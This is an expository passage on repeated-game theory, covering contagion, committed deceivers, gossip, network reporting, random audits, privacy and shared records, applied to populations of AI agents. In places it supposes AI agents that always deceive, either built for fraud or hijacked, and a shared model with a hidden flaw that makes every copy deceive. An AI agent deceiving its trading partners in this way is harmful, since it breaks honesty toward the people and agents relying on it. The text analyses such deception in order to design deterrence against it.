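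By then, switching makes sense. The buyer assumes that the seller has cheated in every round, since a seller that has already set off a future collapse may as well keep taking its gains. After a long first phase, nearly every buyer will have met that seller and be ready to switch, so one buyer holding back would hardly slow the collapse. The second phase covers the case where a buyer happened to meet the same cheat in every round and so knows that no other buyer has met it. Sellers make low effort in this phase anyway, so the cheap product is the better purchase, and the cheat will spread the contagion later whatever this buyer does.

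The theorem covers games that have a strict one-shot equilibrium and some outcome from which only one side is tempted to deviate. If the population is large enough and the agents are patient enough, they can come close to the payoffs of honest trade. But the first phase makes punishment spread far more slowly than in ordinary contagion. A cheating seller meets one buyer per round, and its victims do not yet pass the news on. The seller would need about 7,500 rounds on average to meet all 1,000 buyers, whereas contagion in the honesty game reaches 1,000 agents in about 13 rounds.

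Giving buyers an outside option can also make punishment attractive. In *Social Norms and Trust among Strangers*, Xie and Lee (2012) found that contagion can work in a trust game only if investors have such an option, and that its payoff must approach the payoff from trust as the group grows. In a large group, investors must therefore gain almost nothing by trusting instead of taking the outside option.

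### Everything patient strangers can sustain

Contagion punishes everybody alike, so it cannot support an outcome in which, for example, one agent may lie while the others must be honest. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved that sufficiently patient strangers can sustain such outcomes. Their theorem covers any finite, symmetric two-player game and any fixed, even number of agents N of at least four. Matching need not be uniform, but every way of pairing the population must be possible. Each agent sees its partner's action perfectly, and all agents share the same count of rounds. The set of attainable payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are agents, so that each agent can be rewarded or punished separately. Under these conditions, patient agents can obtain any payoffs that anonymity allows and that give each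 agent more than it could secure alone.

The proof relies on the other N − 1 agents always being able to work out what the remaining agent did by pooling what they saw. Suppose A lies to B while C and D are honest with each other. Agents that were honest and met honesty come in pairs, as do agents that lied and met a lie. B, C and D count two agents of the first kind and none of the second. Both numbers are even, so A is in neither group and must have been in a match where only one side lied. B was honest and met a lie, and neither C nor D lied, so A was the liar.

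The agents have no channel for pooling this information, so they communicate through their actions. A sender transmits a 1 by lying for T rounds and then being honest for T rounds, and a 0 by doing the reverse, while the others mostly stay honest. If T is large, every receiver will probably meet the sender in both halves. Another agent that lies during the message can turn it into an error but has little chance of turning a 1 into a 0. The group deters such lies by punishing everyone after an error. Occasionally, a randomly chosen agent jams the message, so a receiver that sees an unlikely pattern of lies suspects jamming and does not conclude that it alone knows the message.

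Play proceeds in blocks, each consisting mostly of ordinary meetings. At the end of a block, the agents exchange information about a few randomly chosen rounds, so no one knows in advance which lies will be exposed. Each agent acts as arbiter for one other and adjusts that agent's payoff in the next block, so the group can punish a liar and compensate the agents whose payoffs fell because they punished it.

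This is very slow. Among 1,000 agents, a sender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to meet everyone, so sending one bit takes about 15,000 rounds, and sending one bit from every agent takes about 15 million. The theorem fixes N before letting δ approach 1, so it holds despite any such delay. Deb and colleagues present the theorem as a benchmark and consider the construction much too complicated to describe real behaviour. They conclude that records or other institutions, if they have a role among patient, error-free strangers, must either help agents that are not patient enough or allow simpler and more robust equilibria.

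### False alarms in a large population

All these results assume that honest conduct never looks like deceit. Under Kandori's original strategy, a single error eventually ends honest conduct throughout the population. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, Kandori thought this fragility might be the main reason such norms are rare.

Ellison's restarts help if errors are rare enough for the given N. Suppose each agent accidentally deceives with independent probability ε in each round. In the example with a million agents and g = 0.2, the restart probability approaches about 9% as δ approaches 1, so the average wait for a restart levels off at about 11 rounds. If ε is small enough, contagions are also rare, and almost every meeting is honest. Threads survive rare errors in a weaker sense, because each one eventually collapses for good, but so far in the future that agents lose little.

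The larger N is, the smaller ε must be. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, a million agents produce about 100 false alarms every round, and the chance of a round without any is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. After each restart, contagion therefore begins immediately from about 100 places and reaches half the population in about twelve rounds.

More frequent restarts can't fix this, because the errors also remove the deterrent. When 100 contagions are already spreading, one more lie brings the collapse forward by only about a hundredth of a round. The liar loses far less than the 0.2 it gains, so agents that respond to incentives will lie even right after a restart. To limit false alarms to one per hundred rounds, the million agents would need an error rate of one in 100 million.

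Wolitzky describes this as a problem with the order of limits. Ellison's result holds if N stays fixed while ε goes to zero, but not if N grows while the expected number of errors per round, Nε, stays constant. Keeping ε constant as N grows is worse still. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that with a constant error rate, cooperation is impossible once (1 − δ)N^(1/4) is large, even if agents recognize each other. If the population grows 10,000-fold, this bound raises the minimum value of 1/(1 − δ) tenfold, whereas contagion without errors takes only about 13 more rounds. Models designed for substantial noise, such as one by Fudenberg and Wolitzky, give agents some information about a partner's history.

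Restarts also work only if an agent that deceived by accident is honest again afterwards. Ellison noted that contagion strategies would fail if even one agent always deceived.

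## Agents that always deceive, when no one can be recognised

A committed deceiver may be an agent that its operator built for fraud, or one that an attacker has taken over. A single deceiver is enough to defeat contagion, and a large population is likely to contain at least one. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a committed deceiver, the probability that a group contains none is 0.37 for 1,000 agents and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 agents.

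Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no strategy, contagion or otherwise, can sustain honesty in a large anonymous population with a few committed deceivers, unless the agents have a very good idea of how many deceivers there are.

### What the theorem assumes

The agents must be anonymous, which here means that an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on which others do. This is true in the honesty game if agents don't know whom they face when they choose. Honesty is then like a public good, since only the honest agent loses by it and everyone else is equally likely to benefit.

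Nobody knows exactly how many committed deceivers there are, and for every n, the probability that there are n has to be close to the probability that there are n + 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky call such a distribution smooth. For example, the distribution is smooth when the population is large and each agent is independently a committed deceiver with the same probability.

Deceit must also pay more than honesty whenever two agents in the population choose differently, a property called pairwise dominance. If k of the N agents are honest in some round, a deceiver's expected payoff is higher than an honest agent's by

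[kg + (N − k)ℓ + 1]/(N − 1).

This is always more than the smaller of g and ℓ, so deceit is pairwise dominant in the honesty game.

The theorem holds however patient the agents are (for every δ) and however good their information is. Even if all agents see every action after each round and so have a complete list of liars, an agent can't use the list because it can't tell whether its next partner is on it.

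### Why one more liar makes too little difference

The proof is simplest when g = ℓ = 1, so that an honest act lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Agents that are not committed deceivers are called "responsive" here, because they respond to incentives. They are honest in some share h of their meetings. When responsive agents meet each other, each gets 2h − h = h on average. A committed deceiver that meets a responsive agent gets 2h on average, because it is never honest itself. Meetings with committed deceivers give a responsive agent at most 0. So if uₙ is the average payoff of responsive agents when there are n committed deceivers, a committed deceiver gets at least 2uₙ.

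Suppose a responsive agent, A, deceives in every meeting. If there are n committed deceivers, the other agents see exactly what they would see if A were a committed deceiver too, making n + 1. A therefore gets what a committed deceiver gets when there are n + 1 of them, which is at least 2uₙ₊₁.

A doesn't know n, so it has to average over the possibilities. Let U be its average of uₙ and U′ its average of uₙ₊₁, the payoff that responsive agents could expect with one more deceiver around. A keeps to its strategy only if

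U ≥ 2U′.

In other words, one extra liar has to cut the expected payoff of responsive agents at least in half. But if n and n + 1 are almost equally likely for every n, the two averages are almost the same. Let Δ measure how much the distribution changes when every number in it goes up by one. Since uₙ is never above 1, U − U′ can't exceed Δ. (The full proof counts negative values of uₙ as 0.) Combining the two conditions gives U ≤ 2Δ. For other payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky derived the following limit in an earlier draft:

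U ≤ Δ(1 + g)/min(g, ℓ).

The discount factor cancels out. Because A plans to deceive in every future round, greater patience adds equal weight to its future punishment and its future gains.

To see why better information doesn't help, imagine 10,000 agents, each with an independent 10% chance of being a committed deceiver, and a public counter that shows exactly how many agents deceived in each round. The expected number of committed deceivers is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. If the counter shows 1,001, nobody can tell whether there are 1,001 committed deceivers or 1,000 and one responsive agent who lied. If everyone were punished whenever the count passed 1,000, punishment would occur about half the time even if every responsive agent were honest. If the threshold were raised to 1,100, a single agent's choice would hardly ever affect whether punishment occurred.

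### How much uncertainty is enough

More exactly, Δ compares a responsive agent's beliefs about the number of committed deceivers with the same beliefs moved up by one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of numbers. This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible number in common. In a large population with independent types and one expected deceiver, they look like this:

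| Number of deceivers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if A follows its strategy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Probability if A always deceives | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The largest difference is at zero, so Δ is 1/e, or about 0.37. For any distribution with a single peak, Δ equals the probability of the most likely number. If the expected number of deceivers, n, is fairly large, Δ is about 1/√(2πn). The next table gives the limits on U that follow from these values.

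| Expected deceivers | Δ | Limit on U, g = ℓ = 1 | Limit on U, g = ℓ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | none |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

U would be close to 1 if almost every meeting were honest. With ten expected deceivers and g = ℓ = 1, responsive agents get at most a quarter of that on average. This holds even in a population of ten million, where an agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a committed deceiver in a given round. At that size the deceivers do very little direct harm, and almost all the loss comes from the other agents, which no longer have enough reason to be honest.

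These are upper limits, and agents may do worse. When the expected number of committed deceivers is one, very patient agents using contagion get about 0.37, the probability that there are none. The limit in this case is 0.74, so some other strategy might do better.

If the share of committed deceivers stays fixed as the population grows, Δ and honesty both go to zero. If the expected number of committed deceivers stays at one, Δ stays at 0.37 and the theorem never rules out honesty entirely. With g = ℓ = 1, the theorem doesn't limit honesty when fewer than about 0.7 deceivers are expected. In a population of ten million, that would mean fewer than one committed deceiver per 14 million agents.

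The result also holds if some agents are committed to other strategies, such as always being honest. Responsive agents may then gain by lying to them, so the limit on the population's average payoff rises with the share of agents committed to these other strategies.

### Known numbers and shared models

A large number of committed deceivers does much less damage if everyone knows the number. Suppose exactly 100 of 1,000 agents are committed deceivers, though nobody knows which. If A starts lying as well, there will be 101, and the others can eventually detect this and punish it. Δ is then 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that sufficiently patient agents could then get close to

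1 − (1 + ℓ)n/(N − 1),

the payoff when all responsive agents are honest and the n committed deceivers lie. They have not proved this. In the example with ℓ = 1, it comes to 0.80, far above the limit of 0.25 for a population with an uncertain number that averages ten.

However, the count would have to be nearly exact. If an audit narrowed the number to ten consecutive, equally likely values, Δ would be 0.1 and, with g = ℓ = 1, U could be at most 0.2. With three possible values, the limit would be 0.67, and it would disappear only with two or fewer.

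AI agents might also become committed deceivers together, because many run on the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Sugaya and Wolitzky do not discuss AI, but we can apply their measure to an extreme case. Suppose 1,000 agents run one model, which has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy always deceive. The number of committed deceivers is either 0 or 1,000. If A is responsive, the model is sound and there are no committed deceivers, so A would be the only liar if it began to deceive. Δ is again 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out contagion or some other strategy keeping all the agents honest when the model is sound, which would give an expected payoff of about 0.99. If the same 1% risk applied to each agent independently,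 the limit would be 0.25.

A shared model can make honesty easier to enforce, but also creates a risk that reputation can do nothing about. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a fleet of agents built on the same AI and find that adding more agents does not reduce the risk of a common fault. If every copy deceives, no responsive agents are left to punish anyone.

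Using several models doesn't necessarily make the theorem apply again. With 900 agents split equally among three models, each either sound or flawed, the number of committed deceivers can only be 0, 300, 600 or 900, so one extra liar would still stand out. The models may not fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. But correlation between models changes only how likely each of the four numbers is and doesn't make any other number possible, so Δ is still 1.

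Differences between individual agents fill the gaps. Operators give copies of the same model different instructions and tools, and an attacker can hijack one copy without touching the rest. If the model is sound but each of the 1,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, Δ falls back to 0.13 and the limit on U to 0.25. Adding the risk of a model-wide flaw doesn't change this, because Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition allows types that are independent only conditional on a common shock. Real populations of agents probably face both risks, and the independent one is then enough for the theorem to apply.

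### Splitting into smaller groups

A large population could try to avoid the problem by dividing into groups, each with few or no committed deceivers. It isn't enough for agents to meet some partners slightly more often than others. With g = ℓ = 1, a version of the theorem still holds as long as no pair is more than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as any other.

Separate groups can work, but their members give up trade with everyone outside. Sugaya and Wolitzky study this trade-off for very patient agents, each of which is a committed deceiver with independent probability ε. Suppose a group uses contagion, and the useful trade available to each member is proportional to group size. A group of N agents is then worth about N(1 − ε)ᴺ to each member. With ε = 1%, this value is 9 for a group of 10, 37 for a group of 100 and only 0.04 for a group of 1,000. The best size is about 1/ε, or 100 agents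 here. Even at this size, a group has a 63% chance of containing a committed deceiver and losing nearly all its value.

Better strategies might allow somewhat larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider strategies that remain optimal even for an agent that learns how many committed deceivers there are. With g = ℓ = 1, each additional deceiver then cuts responsive agents' payoff by at least half, and the best group size doubles to about 2/ε. They conjecture, but have not proved, that patient agents can get arbitrarily close to the payoffs used in this calculation.

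In older models of local trust, groups stay small because agents are too impatient, so cooperation becomes global as δ approaches 1. Here groups have to stay small even when δ is almost 1, and they can grow only if committed deceivers become rarer. The best groups are smaller still if access to more partners brings diminishing returns. For instance, an agent that needs only one reliable source of shipping prices gains little from having a hundred to choose from. A group also has to be able to keep outsiders out, so its members can't be completely anonymous.

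### When agents can punish one another individually

Agents that recognise their partners can punish a liar and stay honest with everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, examine when this makes cooperation possible. They let agents have names, but still assume that the game treats them all alike.

Whether responsive agents can stay honest alongside agents that always deceive depends on whether the group can push a deceiver's payoff below the population average. Sugaya and Wolitzky call an action population dominant if an agent that takes it always gets more than the average, by an amount at least proportional to the share of agents taking other actions. If the committed agents' action is population dominant and their number is smoothly distributed, the earlier theorem still applies with the same Δ, and responsive agents almost always take that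 action too, even if they are very patient and see everything.

The extension also requires that no agents' types be especially closely linked. Suppose A and B are known to run the same model, and each is a committed deceiver only if the model is flawed. If A lies while B is honest, the others know that A is lying by choice, and the theorem's conclusion would typically fail.

Deceiving everyone is not population dominant in the honesty game if agents recognize their partners. If one of 1,000 agents is a known liar, the other 999 can deceive it and be honest with each other. The liar then gets 0, while each of the others gets about 0.999.

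Rewards are less effective than punishments. Suppose each agent can pay to test data providers and publish the results for everyone, and can also send money to any other agent, losing one cent of each dollar in the transfer. Any reward for testing has to come from other members, and an agent that neither tests nor pays always does better than the average. Doing neither is therefore population dominant, so testing almost disappears in a large population where the number of committed free riders is smoothly distributed. If the group can instead fine agents for not testing, without needing their consent, testing becomes possible again.

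Rewards can work if they come from a separate group of payers who are known to respond to incentives, or from a single such payer with enough money. But if each payer independently has some chance of being committed to paying nothing, then in a large population almost all payers stop paying, and the agents stop working.

Recognition may also fail to help when honesty greatly benefits third parties. Suppose an honest act lowers the agent's own payoff by C, raises its partner's by B, and raises every other agent's by X, perhaps because others later reuse the data. When two agents are honest with each other, each gains B − C and every bystander gains 2X. If 2X is greater than B − C, an agent that everyone shuns still does better than those who shun it, so deceit is population dominant. With B = 3 and C = 1, this happens when X exceeds 1.

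If X is below that threshold, patient agents can keep each other honest despite the committed deceivers. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's construction, every responsive agent reveals itself in the first round by doing something a committed deceiver would never do. The responsive agents then cooperate with each other and treat anyone who didn't reveal itself as a committed deceiver. An agent that pretends to be a committed deceiver loses the benefits of cooperation, and one that reveals itself late gets a low payoff as punishment. The patience required does not grow with the population, but the construction requires every agent to see every action.

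## Recognising partners, and how much information must travel

If agents see only their own meetings, recognising a partner helps less. Each agent can remember how that partner treated it, but it has no direct evidence of how the partner treated others.

### When each pair can police itself

Retaliation by the victim alone does little to deter cheating when two agents rarely meet again, but it limits the damage from committed deceivers. A deceiver can cheat each agent only once, and the others carry on as before.

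Leaving committed deceivers aside, the threat of such retaliation keeps agents honest if

g ≤ δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)].

The largest gain from lying that pairs can deter therefore depends on (1 − δ)N, the size of the population relative to the number of meetings an agent cares about. With 1 − δ = 0.0001, an agent gives substantial weight to roughly its next 10,000 meetings. Among 1,000 agents, it will meet the same partner about ten times in that span, and pairs can deter lies that gain up to 10. Among a million agents, (1 − δ)N is 100. The agent has about a 1% chance of meeting the same partner again in that span, and pairs can deter only lies that gain up to 0.01.

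*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that committed deceivers are no obstacle when (1 − δ)N is close to zero. Its main negative result covers the opposite case, in which any two agents rarely meet.

### One bit per meeting

In that case, third parties have to punish liars. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that each agent is independently a committed deceiver with some fixed probability. Agents recognise and remember their partners and see their partners' actions without error, but they can't talk. As (1 − δ)N grows without limit, the average payoff in every equilibrium falls to zero, which is the payoff when everyone deceives.

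Committed deceivers make it useless to punish everyone for one lie, just as they did when agents were anonymous. The group has to punish liars individually, so a victim must identify the liar to agents that will meet the liar later. If agents can't talk, the victim can do this only through its own actions. Each action is either honest or deceitful, so it carries at most one bit, while recording which of the N agents have lied takes on the order of N bits.

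Everything agent A has seen can be treated as a string of k yes-or-no answers, which may depend on whether another agent, B, is a committed deceiver. If k = 1, this dependence is greatest, on average over all agents, when the answer works like a majority vote, in which each of N voters changes the result with a probability of about 1/√N. With k answers, splitting the voters into k groups and holding a separate vote in each raises the probability to about √(k/N). Sugaya and Wolitzky show that no other scheme does better by more than a constant factor, which depends on how common committed deceivers are.

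A learns two bits per round, its own action and its partner's. B's conduct can therefore affect what A has seen by only about √(2/[(1 − δ)N]) over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds that B cares about. When (1 − δ)N is large, B's lies make almost no difference to how others treat it, so B has no reason to be honest. The argument still holds if all agents know who met whom in every round.

The theorem describes a limit, and the collapse can be slow to arrive. For g = ℓ = 1, the inequalities in the proof give these upper bounds on how often responsive agents are honest:

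| Chance of being a committed deceiver | (1 − δ)N = 100 | (1 − δ)N = 10,000 | (1 − δ)N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | no limit | 28% | 2.8% |

In the example with a million agents, (1 − δ)N is 100. Pairs acting alone can't deter a lie with g = 1, but if committed deceivers are rare, the theorem doesn't rule out a more complex scheme that could. The theorem also assumes that agents become committed deceivers independently. The more correlated their types are, as they might be among copies of one AI model, the larger (1 − δ)N has to be for the theorem to apply. With perfect correlation, the argument fails.

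### What gossip adds

Suppose now that two matched agents can talk before they act. In the simpler of Sugaya and Wolitzky's two schemes, each agent keeps a blacklist of agents that it believes have deceived a responsive partner. When two agents meet, they first exchange blacklists and add each other's entries to their own. A responsive agent then deceives its partner if that partner is on its list. Otherwise, it is honest.

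News of a lie spreads about as fast as contagion does. In the appendix to the published version, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove that with high probability the news reaches everyone within a number of rounds proportional to log N, even if the liar refuses to pass it on. In a population of a million, a liar again meets about 20 honest partners before everyone shuns it, but now the others stay honest with each other.

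The next table shows the largest gain from lying that agents can deter, with and without gossip, at δ = 0.9999. For simplicity, it leaves out committed deceivers and assumes that agents report truthfully.

| N | (1 − δ)N | (1 − δ) ln N | Largest g, pairs alone | Largest g, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0014 | 0.01 | about 500 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.0021 | 0.00001 | about 340 |

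Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition for gossip to work is that (1 − δ) log N be close to zero. No form of talk between matched agents can work under a much weaker condition, because at most 2ᵗ agents can know of a lie after t rounds. If (1 − δ) log N is very large, the liar hardly cares what happens once the news has spread, and deceit is the only equilibrium.

Unlike contagion, gossip can spread news about many agents in one meeting, but this requires long messages. If agents can choose among only κ possible messages, honesty still collapses when (1 − δ)N/log κ grows without limit, so the number of bits in a message must grow at least in proportion to (1 − δ)N. If patience rises much more slowly than population size, the required length is nearly proportional to N. Agents don't have to use these messages for gossip, but any channel that works must have room for a yes-or-no entry on a sizeable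 fraction of the population.

A list with one bit for each of a million agents takes up 125 kilobytes, which is too long for people to recite to each other but short enough for software to send in a fraction of a second.

### Lies about third parties

The blacklist scheme is only an approximate equilibrium, so an agent may be able to gain slightly by departing from its strategy. An agent that punishes a liar has also deceived a responsive partner, so it could end up on the blacklist itself. The agents can fix this by listing only agents that deceived a partner who was honest in the same meeting.

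The problem is harder in the unlikely event that almost everyone is a committed deceiver. Suppose A comes to believe that B is the only other responsive agent. They meet about once in a million rounds, and at δ = 0.9999 a payoff that distant is weighted by about e⁻¹⁰⁰. A will therefore deceive B even if B has a clean record. The agents could agree to stop being honest whenever responsive agents are scarce, but each would then have to guess whether its partner thinks they are scarce, and what its partner thinks others think. Honesty could then break down even when no agent thinks scarcity is likely.

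Sugaya and Wolitzky's more complicated scheme removes these flaws and gives an exact equilibrium. As in their scheme for agents that see every action, responsive agents reveal themselves in the first round, here by being honest. The agents then pool what they saw and are honest later only if enough of them were honest in that round. An agent that deceives because it failed to learn that enough were honest goes unpunished, since the others can later work out what it had heard.

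The scheme also has to stop agents from distorting reports. Each report lists the agents who passed it on, so A might tell B that it heard from C that D deceived E in round 5. Each agent keeps a separate file on D, containing only reports that reached it through chains without D. When two agents meet, neither reveals its file on the other. D therefore can't block or alter the evidence against itself. Agents also don't have to trust another agent's account of its own past, because each of that agent's partners saw part of it.

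E could still falsely report that D lied. As in Kandori and Matsushima's scheme, E's own future payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it has no motive to lie. But a small bribe or a grudge could sway it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that committed deceivers are selfish but not malicious. Such agents can't act honestly, but they say whatever gets them the best treatment. The theorem doesn't cover agents that want to hurt others. Naming sources protects against one agent distorting the news, but not against several that support each other's stories. Either gap would be serious where attackers can run their own agents.

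### Which networks can carry the news

News can travel by many routes when agents are matched at random, but it may have far fewer when they talk only to fixed contacts. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies agents that see only their neighbours' actions and send messages only to their neighbours. If they are patient enough, such agents can sustain any attainable payoffs in every game that meets a standard technical condition if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any single agent leaves all the others connected.

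A ring is 2-connected, but a star, where every agent talks only to a central hub, is not. The hub can suppress or invent reports, and nobody can check them by another route. A registry that handles all reports can do the same, so agents that rely on it need some other reason to trust it.

In a 2-connected network, any two agents lie on a common loop, so news can travel between them in two directions. Benso's protocol uses this to expose false reports. Each message carries a new random number. If agent J sends a false report, a neighbour that knows it is false sends a warning containing the number from J's message. An agent on J's other side has the same number and can match the warning to the report. Agents that didn't hear from J can't forge a matching warning, because they don't know the number. An agent believes a report only after hearing it repeatedly without a matching warning.

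The protocol is slow. On a ring of 1,000 agents, it guarantees that within about two million rounds everyone will know who deceived. It also assumes that at most one agent departs from its strategy in any round. Benso conjectures that handling k such agents at once would require a 2k-connected network, which needs many more links.

### How much information there is per agent

Even if news reached everyone immediately, it might contain too little information. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) let N, δ and the quality of monitoring vary together. Each agent's action produces an outcome with its own independent noise, and all signals depend on these outcomes. Let K be the channel capacity, the largest number of bits that one round's signals can carry about the outcomes. If (1 − δ)N/K is large, agents can do little better than short-sighted play.

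The proof builds on the limit that detectability and patience place on each agent's incentives, which applied to two partners as well. With independent noise, signals that carry K bits can make only so many agents' lies detectable. Averaged over the population, detectability is at most proportional to K/N. The average gain from deceit that a group can deter is therefore at most proportional to

√(K/[(1 − δ)N]).

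Suppose a million agents see only one public figure each round, the share of deliveries that failed, rounded to a whole percentage. The figure has 101 possible values, so K is at most 6.7 bits, however many agents there are. In random matching, each agent gets its own signal about its partner, so K grows in proportion to N. Rating systems that keep a separate score for each seller also provide more information as the market grows. Wolitzky concludes that groups monitored through a single aggregate figure have too little information, while randomly matched agents have enough, but it is spread among them.

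The noise assumption is essential. If actions never went wrong and everyone could see whether anyone had lied, a single bit would be enough for a group of any size, because every lie would set off the punishment.

The limit also applies to the average agent, so a few agents with strong temptations can stay honest with little information. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, one seller trades with many buyers, and only the seller is tempted to cheat. Suppose everyone sees the quality delivered, which differs from what the seller intended 2% of the time. The seller can then sustain about 98% of the value of honest trade once δ exceeds 0.52, however many buyers there are. If buyers have no way to cheat, a market needs information only about its sellers.

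### Random audits

A group can supply the necessary information by checking a few agents at random. Suppose an auditor picks K of the N agents in each round and publishes what they did. A liar is among them with probability K/N. If the audit is accurate and the group takes everything from a liar it catches, an agent is honest when

g ≤ δK/[(1 − δ)N].

With a million agents and δ = 0.9999, the right-hand side is about K/100. Auditing 100 agents per round, or one in 10,000, is just enough to deter lies with g = 1. At δ = 0.99, the auditor would have to check about 10,000 agents per round.

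If actions can go wrong by accident, the punishment has to be milder. Sugaya and Wolitzky use long blocks, as review strategies do, and adjust each agent's payoff in the next block according to a running tally of its audits. They prove that patient agents can come close to any payoffs that improve on one-shot play if (1 − δ)N log N/K is close to zero. The extra log N arises because the scheme breaks down for the rest of the block if even one agent's tally becomes extreme by chance. This is more likely with more agents, so the tallies have to be more reliable. Apart from this factor, random auditing needs no more information than the theorem requires of any scheme.

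### Why collective punishment does far worse

Audits work because the group can punish the agent it caught. Sugaya and Wolitzky also study equilibria in which all agents' future payoffs rise and fall together. In these equilibria, agents play short-sightedly unless 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with N, even if the group sees every agent's outcome perfectly.

The best collective scheme is a tail test, which punishes everyone when the number of bad outcomes passes a threshold. Setting the threshold involves the same tradeoff as it did for the public counter of lies. If it is low, an honest group is often punished, and if it is high, a single lie rarely changes whether the group is punished.

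Suppose g = 1, an honest agent raises a flag 2% of the time and a deceiver 90% of the time, and the group wants to keep at least half the value of honesty. With 100 agents, the threshold must be seven flags, and 1/(1 − δ) must be at least about 180. With 1,000 agents, the threshold must be 65 flags, and one agent's lie so rarely changes whether the group reaches it that 1/(1 − δ) must be about 2 × 10¹⁵. If the group can fine each agent for its own flags, the fine of about 1.14 that worked for two partners works for a group of any size.

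Sugaya and Wolitzky note that large groups in practice punish rule-breakers individually. Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, a government-sanctioned cartel with more than 7,000 members, monitors each member's sales. It impounds the syrup of those who break the rules and can have them fined. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that fear of a general price war keeps members from breaking the rules.

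### Privacy and punishment

Punishing an individual requires evidence about that individual, which privacy protections are designed to hide. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) formalises this conflict using differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed for publishing statistics about personal data.

Take any agent, and compare the signals that would follow if it were honest with those that would follow if it deceived, while everyone else acts the same. Let P and P′ be the probabilities of some event, such as a warning appearing, in the two cases. The signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every agent and every event,

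P ≤ e^ε P′ + γ,

and the same holds with P and P′ exchanged. Here ε and γ measure privacy, and small values mean that no agent's conduct has much effect on what anyone sees.

Pai and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A lie today can change the probabilities of future events only slightly, so it can lower the liar's expected future payoff by at most δ(ε + γ). The liar's gain today counts with weight 1 − δ. Future punishment can therefore deter only lies that gain at most

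δ(ε + γ)/(1 − δ).

If this number is small, agents play close to a one-shot equilibrium in every round.

Suppose the public figure on failed deliveries includes random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point, instead of being rounded. Among a million agents, one agent can change the true share by only 0.0001 percentage points. This gives ε = 0 and γ of about 0.00004. At δ = 0.99, the signal can deter only lies that gain less than 0.4% of the payoff range. At δ = 0.9999, the limit is about 40%, so the theorem rules out much less.

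The same formula applies to audits. Publishing the actions of K agents chosen at random from N is (0, K/N)-differentially private, so the limit is δK/[(1 − δ)N], as it was for the auditor. Checking more agents strengthens the deterrent and weakens privacy in the same proportion.

Pai and colleagues' theorem requires ε and γ to be small, so it does not cover records that attach evidence to a named agent. If a lie raises the chance of a flag on the liar's record from 0.02 to 0.9, then γ must be at least 0.88 when ε is zero, and ε must be at least 3.8 when γ is zero. The theorem does not cover blacklists for the same reason. It also does not cover an agent's own experience of its partner, because deceit harms the victim too much to go unnoticed. It applies mainly to games where each agent has little effect on any other, such as large markets where firms see only the price.

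A named record can still offer some privacy. Suppose the registry randomizes each flag so that it appears 52.5% of the time after a lie and 47.5% of the time after honest conduct. This gives ε of about 0.1, which is usually considered strong protection for a single round. The fine needed to deter a lie with g = 1 rises from about 1.14 to 20. An agent with δ = 0.99 would still pay it, because refusing would lose it future honest trade worth about 99. But the protection weakens over many rounds, because anyone who sees hundreds of these flags can tell a habitual liar from an honest agent.

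The conflict also arises only for agents that are tempted to lie. Pai and colleagues' argument applies to each agent separately, so hiding one agent's conduct weakens only that agent's incentives. In a market where only sellers can cheat, a registry could hide what each buyer did and still publish each seller's record.

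## What a shared record must contain

In a large enough population, news that travels only from partner to partner arrives too late to deter cheating. Wolitzky puts the limit at roughly e^(1/(1 − δ)) agents, or about 22,000 for a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Beyond that size, the population is effectively infinite, and strangers can stay honest only if each agent can look up something about its partner's past before acting.

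An agent can look up its partner's record. Economists distinguish three kinds of record by the facts that can change them. Suppose agent B has just deceived agent C.

| Record | Facts that can change B's record | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | What B did | B deceived |
| Second-order | What B did and what C did | B deceived a partner that was honest |
| Interdependent | What both did, and C's own record | B deceived a partner in good standing |

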